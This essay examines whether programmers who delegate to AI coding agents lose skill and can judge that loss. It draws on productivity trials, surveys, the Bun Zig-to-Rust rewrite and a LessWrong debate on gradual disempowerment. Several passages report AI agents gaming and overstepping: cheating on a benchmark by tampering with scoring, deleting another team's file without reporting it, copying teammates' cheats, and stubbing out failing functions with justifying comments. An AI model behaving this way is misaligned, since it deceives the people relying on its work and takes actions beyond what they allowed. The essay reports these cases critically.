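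Lost skills usually return faster than people first acquired them. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that relearning lists of nonsense syllables he had forgotten took him less time than learning them had. Something similar presumably holds for debugging, but nobody seems to have measured how long an experienced programmer takes to regain that skill, and the six months in the illustrative model came from invented numbers. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that deskilling is in principle the simplest harm of its kind to fix, because the learner only has to resume the practice that AI displaced. The paper also describes deskilling as the easiest to notice, since people start to do worse on assessments they used to pass. Medicine has such assessments, but few programmers take a coding test after they are hired, so a firm might not discover the loss until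 an agent failed.

Quick relearning is most useful to someone who has time for it. A programmer changing jobs can set aside a few weeks to practise. But if a payment system fails on a Friday night and the agents can't fix it, the programmer in charge needs the skill that night, as did the plant operators Bainbridge described.

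## Can programmers tell whether they are losing competence?

Since employers rarely test programmers' unaided skill, most reports of lost skill come from programmers who feel they are losing it. Vermes's *Software Engineers Say They’re Losing the Ability to Code* quotes an experienced engineer who told the news site 404 Media they had forgotten how to build an API in Laravel. An API is the set of requests that lets other programs use a piece of software, and Laravel is a popular toolkit for building websites. The engineer was frightened, and felt "back before I ever wrote a single line of code". Another developer compared the change to how people stopped remembering phone numbers once they had cellphones, and thought their own ability to reason about a design had declined too.

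They may be right, but nobody tested them, and Vermes doesn't say how long the first engineer took to remember. The original report, 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, is largely about developers whose employers require them to use AI, and its reporter invites others under the same pressure to get in touch. People who resent a tool may be quicker to blame it when they have a bad day.

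In The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow*, an engineer at a big technology company who has coded for more than a decade describes taking a coding challenge, half for fun, and getting stuck almost at once. The task, in Java, was to build a tree, a structure in which each item can lead to several others, like folders on a computer. The engineer could have taught someone else the solution but couldn't write it, and gave up.

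This is better evidence than a feeling, but there was no earlier score to compare it with. Programmers have long practised for such challenges before job interviews because everyday work rarely calls for them. The engineer also stopped too soon to learn whether the skill would have come back after an hour. And someone who can still explain the solution has kept the part of the skill that matters most for supervising an agent. It is more worrying that, according to the essay, engineers now hardly look at the code, and its author pastes colleagues' technical questions into an agent and passes on the answers.

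In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, says he surveyed more than 300 software developers in the winter of 2025–26. Most of them had moved from writing code to instructing agents, but he reports nothing from the survey about their skills. He also describes a senior engineer who found that an agent cut a week's task to two days. The engineer later went back to writing most code by hand, after features built with the agent had twice crashed the company's product. He blamed bugs that are hard to spot and the temptation to skip a careful review, both of which could affect a programmer whose skills had not declined.

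One commenter on Newport's post, a manager who had recently returned to programming, had an agent fix a nasty bug in an unfamiliar part of the project. The commenter spent several days carefully checking the fix and got it through a strict code review. The following week, the commenter could barely explain it to their own manager, despite having been satisfied with the work until someone asked about it.

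### Four combinations

All these people noticed something, but a programmer who has lost a skill without noticing has no reason to write to a journalist, so testimony can't show how many such programmers there are. We also can't tell from it who has lost a skill and who only fears they have. Programmers may or may not have lost a skill, and may or may not feel that they have, which makes four possible cases.

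| | Her unaided skill has fallen | Her unaided skill has not fallen |
|---|---|---|
| **She feels less competent** | She used to find out in an afternoon why a program was slowly using up the computer's memory. Without the agent, she is still stuck after two days, as she feared. | She can't remember the command that sorts a list by date, and panics. Once she has looked it up, she finishes as quickly as she did two years ago. |
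| **She feels as competent as ever** | She approves an agent's change to the payment page with her usual confidence, and misses a fault that she would once have caught. | She delegates routine web forms but still debugs the hard problems herself, and she rightly thinks that she is as good as before. |

The programmer who misses the payment fault is in the worst position, because she has no reason to practise or to ask for another reviewer. But a false alarm is harmful too. The programmer who panicked over the sorting command might turn down a job she could do well, or give up a tool that helps her. The same person can also make both mistakes at once, by worrying about syntax, which she could relearn in a day, while failing to notice that she has stopped asking why a fix works.

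### Reasons to feel worse than you are

A programmer working without the agent can easily look up a function name she has forgotten, but forgetting it is embarrassing, and it happens at the start of the work. If she then goes back to the agent, she never gets to the part she can still do.

She may also be comparing herself with the agent rather than with her past self. If an agent does in ten minutes what takes her three hours, she may feel slow even though it always took her three hours. A developer in one of METR's trials compared coding without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

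Some of what programmers report may be grief for work they enjoyed. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people who program with AI to rate their agreement with 26 statements about programming from 1 to 5, once for work with AI and once for work without it. A statement about becoming so focused that time passes unnoticed averaged 4.25 without AI and 3.02 with it. Losing that focus is a real loss to someone who became a programmer for it, but she could lose it entirely and still be able to debug.

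### Reasons to feel better than you are

A finished feature feels like an achievement to the programmer even when an agent wrote the code. Her pride is partly justified, because she chose the task, described it, rejected the first attempt and saw the final version work. But she would have got the same feature even if she had forgotten half of what she knew. In *Cognitive Surrender* (2026), the software engineer Osmani points out that a firm's usual measures, such as the number of pull requests merged, don't show whether an engineer understood a change or merely approved it.

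A programmer would more easily notice that she is losing competence if her agent failed often. Each failure is a chance to find out what she can do alone, though she may just tell the agent to try again. A loss can therefore go unnoticed for longer as agents improve.

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in three countries who used chatbots every day, mostly for things other than programming. The participants most often reported that AI had made them more capable, and this feeling can survive a failure. One business owner relied on a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and went on using the chatbot as before, because she felt it had done so much for her overall. Beacock and colleagues warn that people who feel more capable may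 not have gained lasting ability.

Some of the users had doubts themselves. One man was delighted with how AI improved his data analysis, but he had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum and feared that he was "getting dumb". He could have been right about both, since using AI can improve a person's work while weakening their own arithmetic.

### Slower, but sure they were faster

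The best-known evidence that programmers misjudge themselves comes from METR's first trial of developers' productivity, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly small fixes and features, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw with even odds decided whether the developer could use AI.

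The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts also expected a saving, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few developers, and METR gives a plausible range of 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

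The developers had recorded the time for each task themselves, and their records contradicted their impression afterward. A programmer who wants to know how she is doing should probably keep notes as she works rather than trust her memory of the month.

However, the trial can't show that programmers misjudge their skill, because Becker and colleagues measured speed and didn't test whether anyone had become worse at working without AI. Speed may also be harder to judge than skill, because a developer has to imagine how long the same task would have taken without AI, whereas she can find out whether she can still write a function by trying. The developers used early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had used Cursor before.

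METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, and published an update in February 2026. This time the tasks took about 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and about 4% less for the 47 newcomers. Either result could be due to chance, and METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers were now unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped.)

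This unwillingness doesn't necessarily show that the developers could no longer do the work. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, and an excellent programmer would avoid them too.

Even if AI now speeds programmers up, they may exaggerate by how much. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR examined seven people who reported that the value of their work had increased at least tenfold on two or more measures. It found public examples of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

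METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They knew about the first trial, so they may have learned to discount their impressions, which would suggest that people can get better at judging themselves. But METR acknowledges that its staff may have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less.

### People who did notice

Programmers seemed to judge themselves better in the experiments on learning. In Shen and Tamkin's study, those who learned a new library with AI scored lower on the quiz and also said they had learned less. Afterwards, some called themselves lazy or said they still had many gaps in their understanding, and wished they had paid more attention to how the library worked.

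But they said all this after the fourteen-question quiz, and they may have noticed the gaps only because of it. Working programmers don't get a quiz at the end of a task. The AI users also did worse on the quiz but found it about as difficult as the other group did, so they may not have realized how much they had missed.

Balepur and colleagues have better evidence, because their students rated themselves just after submitting their game, apparently before they saw any questions about its code. Students who had used the agent were less inclined to agree that they understood how their code worked than those who had written it with a chatbot's help. Across both groups, students who gave themselves higher ratings tended to perform better. Their ratings of their understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in how well they answered the questions, and their ratings of how easily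 they could extend the code accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how well they extended it.

A third is respectable for a single question with five possible answers, but many individuals could still be wrong. Part of the match could also come from the difference between the groups. A student who had just watched an agent write her game would know that she understood it less well than if she had written it herself, even if she couldn't tell whether she understood it better or worse than another agent user did. Balepur and colleagues pooled the two groups for this analysis, so it can't show how well students make that second, harder judgment. The students were also judging an hour's work, while a programmer whose skills decline over two years has no such clear contrast to go by.

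The students noticed this but still preferred the agent for future tasks. Even those who had used the chatbot rated the agent higher, at 3.9 out of 5 against 2.7, though they liked the idea of switching between the two at least as much. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Another asked what the point was of learning to build something that AI can build for you, which was a fair question about a game that the students would never open again.

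The programmers Mali and colleagues surveyed between June and September 2026 also noticed a good deal. Two-thirds were software engineers, and the rest were students, researchers or teachers.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I have control over the code's design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I step through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| I lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
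| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |

The programmers felt less in control with AI and lost track of their code more often, but their ratings for finding and fixing bugs hardly changed. They may debug as well as ever because an agent can do the searching for them, or they may have lost skill without noticing. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities because the statement they rated doesn't specify who finds the bug. Someone who asks an agent to fix it might agree as strongly as someone who fixes it alone. The ratings also cover only work with AI, so they don't measure what the programmers could do without it.

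The bug result is harder to interpret because of the nine survey respondents who had never programmed with AI. They expected AI to lower their rating for finding and fixing bugs by 1.78 points, while respondents who used it reported a drop of 0.10. Either people who avoid AI are too pessimistic about it, or people who use it no longer notice the difference. Nine respondents are too few to tell which, and they may avoid AI because they dislike it.

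Mali and colleagues also found that programmers with at least five years' experience saw a larger difference between working with and without AI. Averaged over all 26 statements, their ratings were 0.64 points less favourable with AI, compared with 0.10 for less experienced programmers. Perhaps the experienced programmers can tell what has changed because they remember programming without AI, which most of the less experienced had done for no more than two years. But they may also be nostalgic for their early careers, as Mali and colleagues warn, and the survey's layout may have encouraged this because respondents rated the two ways of working side by side.

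### Cognitive surrender

A programmer who has stopped forming her own opinion of the code is unlikely to notice that her judgment has become less reliable. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny so that it overrides both intuition and deliberate thought. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, the reasoning a person borrows from a machine.

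They tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. According to Osmani's account, when the AI was wrong, people accepted its answer 73% of the time. They were also more confident when they had the AI, even though half of its answers were deliberately false.

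Someone who accepts a wrong answer hasn't necessarily lost the ability to find the right one. Many of those people could presumably have solved the puzzle on their own, just as a programmer who approves a bad change in the evening might have caught the fault in the morning. But if her confidence comes from the AI, she can't use it to judge what she could do without the AI, and it may keep her from feeling the doubt that would have made her check.

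Osmani applies the idea of surrender to coding and contrasts it with offloading, in which a person hands over the work but still judges the result. When an agent removes only the symptom of an error, a programmer who has surrendered feels the same as she would after a proper fix, and she may discover that the error remains only when a related problem appears two weeks later. Osmani thinks programmers are unusually vulnerable to this because generated code runs and looks like the code around it, and because agents explain their choices in the tone of someone who knows the system well. He describes his own experience and that of engineers he knows, and Shaw and Nave tested people on puzzles, so we can't tell from their work how often programmers surrender.

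The teaching organization fast.ai has described a related problem, a false sense of control. A programmer who gives an agent orders all day and sees them carried out can easily feel in charge, even if she couldn't say what the resulting code does when two customers pay at once. Not everyone has this illusion. The programmers in Mali's survey said they had less control with AI, and one of Balepur's students complained that the agent changed things in unexpected places. The illusion may be strongest when the agent works well, because the programmer then sees nothing to contradict it.

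### A test to run on yourself

Osmani recommends writing some code without the agent every week to check one's own calibration. A programmer would learn more from this if someone else could mark the result. She could ask a colleague to choose three bugs that others on the team fixed years ago and restore the code from before each fix, which version history makes easy, for her to fix without the agent. The colleague could also hide five faults in a diff for her to review.

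Before she starts, she writes down how many bugs she expects to fix, how long each will take, and how many of the hidden faults she expects to find. Then she turns off the agent, works with only documentation and ordinary web search, and records how long each fix takes. Finally, without looking at the code, she explains to the colleague how a change she approved last month works and why it was needed. Newport's reader was unable to do this after days of careful review.

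Her predictions matter as much as her results. She is overconfident if she expects to find four faults and finds one, whatever her skill used to be, and she has been worrying too much if she expects one and finds four. Repeating the exercise with new bugs a week later, after a few hours of coding by hand, can show her whether she was only out of the habit. The engineer in *Stack Underflow* might have learned whether that was true of him or her by opening the laptop again.

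She can't learn from this test how good she was before she began to delegate, unless she took a similar one then. Repeating it every few months would at least show whether she is getting better or worse from now on, though three bugs are a very small sample. If such bugs usually take her between one and four hours, one slow afternoon doesn't show that she is getting worse. She also has to let the colleague choose the bugs, because she would be tempted to pick ones she likes, as METR's developers did with their tasks.

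Another weakness of the review exercise is that she knows the diff contains five faults, so she will read it more closely than she would on a Friday afternoon with twenty other diffs waiting. She could find all five and still approve the same faults at work.

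## Are programmers trading low-level skills for greater power over software?

A programmer who did badly on such a test could reply that it measures the wrong skill. Almost no programmer today can write machine code, the instructions a processor carries out, yet few people think this makes programmers powerless. Compilers now translate readable code into machine code for them, and programmers have gone on to build far bigger things. If agents are the next step, a programmer who can no longer write a loop from memory has given up a minor skill for much greater power over software.

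### What compilers took away

To multiply a price by a quantity in machine code, a programmer working on an online shop has to fetch both numbers from memory, put them where the processor can multiply them, and store the result. She may have to rewrite the code for a different kind of processor. In a modern language, she writes `total = price * quantity` and the compiler handles those steps. She no longer decides where the processor keeps each number, which she would hardly ever want to do, and she has more time to decide how the shop should handle refunds. Over the decades, a test of unaided skill at machine code would have shown a steep decline among programmers, even as they became able to do more and more with computers.

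The programmer Obie Fernandez, quoted in Willison (2025), holds a version of this view about agents. He says they take over the "mechanical expression" of a program and leave him with "judgment, tradeoffs, and intent", which he considers his main value. Typing code now feels to him like a waste of time. But he is talking about someone with his experience, and a beginner may not have much judgment yet.

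*“Code was never the hard part” is an insult to all programmers* argues that coding was never the easy part, because companies competed for programmers and paid them well for years. High salaries don't prove this, since firms may have been paying for the judgment that usually came with the coding. But the salaries do suggest that programmers could lose bargaining power to agents even while their power over software grows.

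Oren Eini, who writes the Ayende blog, accepts most of the comparison with compilers but still thinks agents are different. In *Learning to code, 1990s vs 2026*, he recalls that assembly programmers looked down on C programmers, who looked down on Java programmers, who looked down on people gluing libraries together in Python. Each step let people build more with less effort, which he calls "mostly good". But he argues that the earlier steps removed mechanical work, such as managing memory, while delegating to agents "abstracts away the reasoning itself". A programmer needs that reasoning when a detail the tool was supposed to hide causes trouble.

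According to Eini, programmers also lost some knowledge in earlier steps away from low-level work. In the late 1990s, anyone who built a website and put it online had to register a domain, set up a server and get their scripts to run on it. Some developers today don't know which parts of their site run on the server and which run in the visitor's browser. He says this has caused security incidents, such as secret keys ending up in code that every visitor can download.

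### Why people trust compilers

A compiler follows fixed rules about what each line of a program means. Given the same code and settings, it should produce the same result, and if the result is wrong, someone can usually show which rule it broke. Compilers do have bugs. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who leads the Zig programming language, recalls that its makers stopped enabling one optimization by default because they hit too many bugs in LLVM, the compiler toolkit that Zig and Rust both use. But such bugs are rare enough that hardly anyone reads machine code to look for them.

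An agent has to interpret what it is asked to do. If a programmer at a shop tells it to let customers delete their accounts, it has to decide whether to delete their invoices too, which the shop may need for its taxes, and what to do about a parcel already on its way. If she asked again tomorrow, it might decide differently. It may also cheat by making the work look finished without doing what she wanted.

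Agents differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of 20 models. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

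| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. If a programmer delegated 50 jobs a week, each with the same risk, the chance of at least one cheat a week would be about one in three at a rate of 0.8%, and almost nine in ten at 4.1%. Her real risk could be much lower, since many everyday jobs offer no easy way to cheat. It could also be higher, depending on how she sets up the work.

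*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much the setup can affect agents' behavior. In experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, a third cheated at the start when told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% cheated. A compiler's output, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether a compiler on another machine made a mistake.

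People also report such behaviour outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled about 17% of them as reports of destructive actions, and 3.4% counted as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the complaints or knows how many jobs went well in the same period, so the data can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

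Agents can also fall short without cheating. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Most of Epoch's tasks are not programming. They include designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). They are therefore poor evidence of how well agents code, but fairly good evidence of how well they exercise the judgment that a vague request requires. Models may be getting better at such work. When one Epoch researcher first tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task, whereas in October the leading models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). But the two results are hard to compare,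 because a model can score 65% and still fall short of the standard.

As of late 2026, programmers have good reason to check an agent's work, though they rarely need to check a compiler's. But any argument that depends on agents making mistakes will weaken as agents make fewer of them.

### If agents became as dependable as compilers

Suppose agents became so reliable that a programmer could go years without finding a mistake. Her belief that the software does what she asked would almost always be true, even if she couldn't read a line of it. Forgetting how to code would be no worse than forgetting how to navigate by the stars once she has GPS, if the test is whether losing a skill leaves her with false beliefs or unable to get what she wants. The paradox of supervision would mostly disappear too, because she would have so few mistakes to catch.

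A programmer with an ideal agent would still have to know what to ask for. A compiler can be dependable partly because the code it receives already specifies what the program should do. A request in English leaves much of that open, so an agent could carry it out flawlessly and still make a choice she would have made differently. The ideal agent would ask her before deleting invoices, but it couldn't ask about everything. To answer a harder question sensibly, such as whether two systems should share a database, she would need to understand a good deal about the software.

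Even if agents were dependable, the programmer would still depend on whoever supplies them. Many compilers are free, and a copy on her own computer keeps working whatever its makers decide. But she rents most of the best agents. In 2026, US export controls put Anthropic's Fable out of action for a time, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. She could instead run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on her own hardware. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight models scored about as well in October as the top closed models had six or seven months earlier. But open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the models that cheated most in Gray Swan's test, so an agent she runs herself would probably be less dependable for now.

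The programmer's bargaining power is harder to predict. Compilers made software cheaper to write, and demand for it rose so much that the number of programmers grew. The same could happen with agents. But compilers never did a programmer's whole job, and an agent as dependable as a compiler might do most of it.

### How one engineer rewrote Bun

Both sides have used the rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, as an example. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month, and other products, including Claude Code, depend on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator had agents translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model that hadn't yet been released. He therefore had a strong incentive to tell a success story, but he also reports many problems.

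Sumner wanted to change languages because of memory bugs. A program requests memory from the computer and has to return it exactly once. If it doesn't return it, it gradually uses up the machine's memory, and if it uses memory it has already returned, it may crash. Zig mostly leaves this to the programmer, while Rust's compiler rejects most code that gets it wrong. Moving to Rust was therefore a traditional step, in which programmers hand a low-level chore to a tool with fixed rules, but having agents make the move was new.

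Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The agents translated it in 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that translating it by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed other bugs or added features, so he would never have attempted it.

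He made the first two decisions himself: the agents would translate everything at once rather than piece by piece, and the Rust would follow the Zig so closely that it looked mechanically translated. He then spent about three hours with Claude working out how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide for the other agents. He tried the method on three files before running the agents on all 1,448.

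For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation and two others reviewed it for faults. The reviewers saw only the diff, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another agent applied the corrections. Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days, and when something kept going wrong, he changed the agents' instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

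Sumner had to do this within minutes of starting the full run. The agents shared a copy of the project, and some of them used commands that hid or discarded the others' unfinished work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. The stand-ins look a lot like the cheating that Gray Swan measures, since they compile but do nothing. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

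The tests made the project possible. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests. He confirmed that they were really running, tried a number of commands, and read much of the Rust alongside the Zig. On May 14, once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, he merged the new code.

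This rewrite was about as close to a compiler's job as an agent's work gets. The old code already defined what the new code should do, and the tests could check most of it automatically. The Pragmatic Engineer concludes that repeating it would require an extremely thorough set of tests, a large budget and an engineer who knows the code very well. Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer quoted there, thinks that Fable does best on hard, focused tasks where success is clearly defined. So the rewrite is good evidence that agents can help a programmer do more on work of this kind, but much weaker evidence about the open-ended requests that programmers usually handle.

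It also isn't clear that Sumner traded any skill away. He wrote the first version of Bun by hand in a year, before such models existed, and began it by translating another program line by line into Zig. He knew from that experience that translating everything at once would work better. The first supervisors of Bainbridge's automated plants had likewise learned the work by doing it manually. A better test would be a big rewrite five years from now by somebody who has only ever supervised.

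### Were the tests enough?

Kelley objects to Sumner's confidence in the tests because the Zig version passed the same tests and still had many bugs. Kelley therefore doubts that they could catch everything that matters in a million lines of code that no human had reviewed.

Bun's tests check whether it does certain things correctly, but many of the old memory bugs appeared only in unusual circumstances that no test covered. The tests were better suited to checking the translation into Rust, where the agents mostly had to preserve existing behaviour. Rust's compiler could also catch memory mistakes that the tests had missed, but about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes some of its checks. Two agents reviewed each change and Sumner read part of the result, but no person read all of it.

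Some mistakes did get through. By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and his team had fixed them all. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a single line both carried out a step and checked that it had succeeded. In Zig, the whole line always runs. The Rust version used a kind of check that is left out of the finished product, so the step was left out too, and some developers' web pages stopped updating properly as they edited them. A reviewer comparing the two versions would see nearly identical lines and could easily approve the change unless they knew this difference, which is the kind of knowledge people call low-level and expect to do without.

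Kelley also doubts that Rust deserves the credit for Bun's improvements. He argues that Bun's developers could have made it faster and smaller in Zig, and that programmers remove bugs mainly by spending time on them. He is not neutral, since he had fallen out with Sumner long before the rewrite and was glad to see Bun leave Zig. But Bun's release notes partly support him. According to the notes, Claude Code used less than half as much processor time at busy moments after moving to the new version because of changes to how Bun manages memory and schedules clean-up, which have little to do with the choice of language. Sumner's account gives one reason to credit Rust. His team had tried to fix a group of memory leaks in Zig but didn't merge the fix, because it was harder to be confident in it without an equivalent of Rust's automatic clean-up.

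Kelley hadn't thought the technology was good enough for such a rewrite, and he concedes that Sumner pulled it off.

### What happened when people used it

Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June. Startup became 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed," Sumner says. By July he had counted 128 bugs that were reproducible in the last Zig version and fixed in the Rust version.

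Engineers at Prisma, a company that runs its customers' apps on Bun, had found that the Zig version could keep using more memory until the system shut it down. In a test that read the same file repeatedly, memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds on the Zig version, but stayed below about 120 megabytes after 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. The Zig version also stopped answering database requests when an app woke from a pause, because it kept waiting for connections that no longer existed. The Rust version recovered. Prisma launched its service on a test release of the Rust version, but says that people still need to review the translated code and rework it in pieces small enough for a human to think about.

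At least one user, Hulk in Public, left Bun, objecting in *I've Given Up on Bun* to how the developers work rather than to either language. Users can object to this before the program crashes, because their trust in it depends partly on whether they think somebody understands it.

### The argument that Bun is a case of gradual disempowerment

*Bun's Migration from Zig to Rust as a Potential Case Study* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong written before Sumner published his account, proposes Bun as a small-scale model of gradual disempowerment. According to the post, Bun's developers once wrote the code themselves and understood it line by line. Later they delegated the coding to agents but still knew the language. Now agents have rewritten everything in a language that is harder to read, the code has grown enormously, and even the supervision consists largely of tests and other agents.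 The post concludes that human control over Bun has become more and more indirect, and that the consequences will spread because so much other software depends on Bun.

The author is right that Bun matters to other software. The history is also plausible, but it makes the rewrite less of a turning point than the title suggests. According to the post, Sumner's team had stopped typing code before Anthropic bought the company. If they lost control when they stopped writing the code, they lost it while Bun was still written in Zig.

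The claim that the code exploded in size is much weaker. The post compares about 600,000 lines of Zig with more than a million lines of Rust. The Rust figure is probably the number of lines the merge added, including comments and blank lines. *AI and Rust triggers*, a discussion on a forum for the FreeBSD operating system, includes a count that uses the same method for both languages.

| Who counted | Zig | Rust | Growth |
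|---|---|---|---|
| The LessWrong post | about 600,000 | over 1,000,000 | at least 67% |
| The FreeBSD forum, code only | 574,563 | 732,281 | 27% |
| The FreeBSD forum, with comments and blank lines | 711,112 | 929,213 | 31% |

The author says Rust usually takes fewer lines, so growth of about 30% still needs explaining. One likely reason is that Sumner told the agents to imitate the Zig code rather than write the way a Rust programmer would.

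The Rust code's imitation of the Zig also counts against the claim that the team can no longer understand its own code. Sumner says anyone who understood the Zig will understand the Rust, and in his examples the two versions look alike almost line for line. In Naur's terms, the team could keep its theory of the program, because the parts and the reasons for them stayed the same. Prisma's engineers found the new code easier to contribute to than the old. If Sumner had asked for a new design, he might well have ended up with a program without anyone having a theory of it.

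The whole project took 11 days, and Sumner supervised for most of them, mainly by watching the process rather than reading its output. So the author is right that control became indirect, but the agents finishing in six days doesn't show that people supervised very little, as the author infers. Indirect control also isn't necessarily weaker. A programmer who uses a compiler controls the processor indirectly, and she can make it do far more than someone who writes machine code by hand. To show that the Bun team has less control, one would need an example of a change to Bun that the team wanted and could have made before but can't make now. The post gives no such example, and the most obvious case suggests the opposite, because the team had wanted to get rid of Bun's memory bugs for years.

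### "All gradual disempowerment is local empowerment"

Several readers of the post made similar objections. One thought that people had become more powerful because they could now change software on a scale that was once impossible. This reader agreed that people were getting worse at reading and writing code, but said they were replacing that skill with thinking at a higher level. The reader doubted that this could go on forever, and called it a step towards gradual disempowerment only in the sense that inventing the computer was one.

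Another reader saw nothing new in it, because programmers have long built software they didn't understand by pasting together answers from Stack Overflow without really reading them. That is true, and it's a useful warning against imagining a past in which everyone understood their code. But the amount of code matters, and nobody ever pasted in a million lines in 11 days. A programmer who pastes in 20 lines also has to make them fit, which an agent would do for her, and she usually learns something when they don't.

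A third commenter compared Bun to modern farming. People still decide what they want from farming, but they could no longer feed everyone without machines. On this view, the danger is fragility rather than disempowerment. The two overlap more than the comparison suggests, because anyone who can switch off the machines that feed a country has great power over it.

One reader in the discussion thought that people had become more powerful. The best reply was that "all gradual disempowerment is local empowerment", and that the reader was rejecting the premise rather than disputing the argument. In the theory of Kulveit and colleagues, people hand things over to AI because each handover helps them. If handovers weakened people straight away, they would stop, and the disempowerment wouldn't be gradual. The theory therefore predicts that Sumner can now do more than before, so this doesn't refute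 it.

The reply is correct as far as it goes, but agents should also make Sumner more powerful if the opposite view is right and they are simply better tools, like compilers. Sumner's greater power therefore can't help anyone choose between the two views. The reply also doesn't imply that every local gain is a step towards disempowerment. Someone who read it that way could count any success or failure with AI as evidence for the thesis.

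Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Bun's developers are gradually losing control of it. She expects to see them achieve impressive things in the short run with a probability of 95% if they are losing control, and also 95% if they aren't. When she sees the rewrite succeed, she should still think the chance is 30%. Now suppose that the agents become unavailable for a month and the team can't repair a serious fault that it could once have repaired alone. If she thinks there is a 60% chance of this when the team is losing control and only 10% when it isn't, her estimate should rise to

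0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

If the team repairs the fault, her estimate should fall to about 16%.

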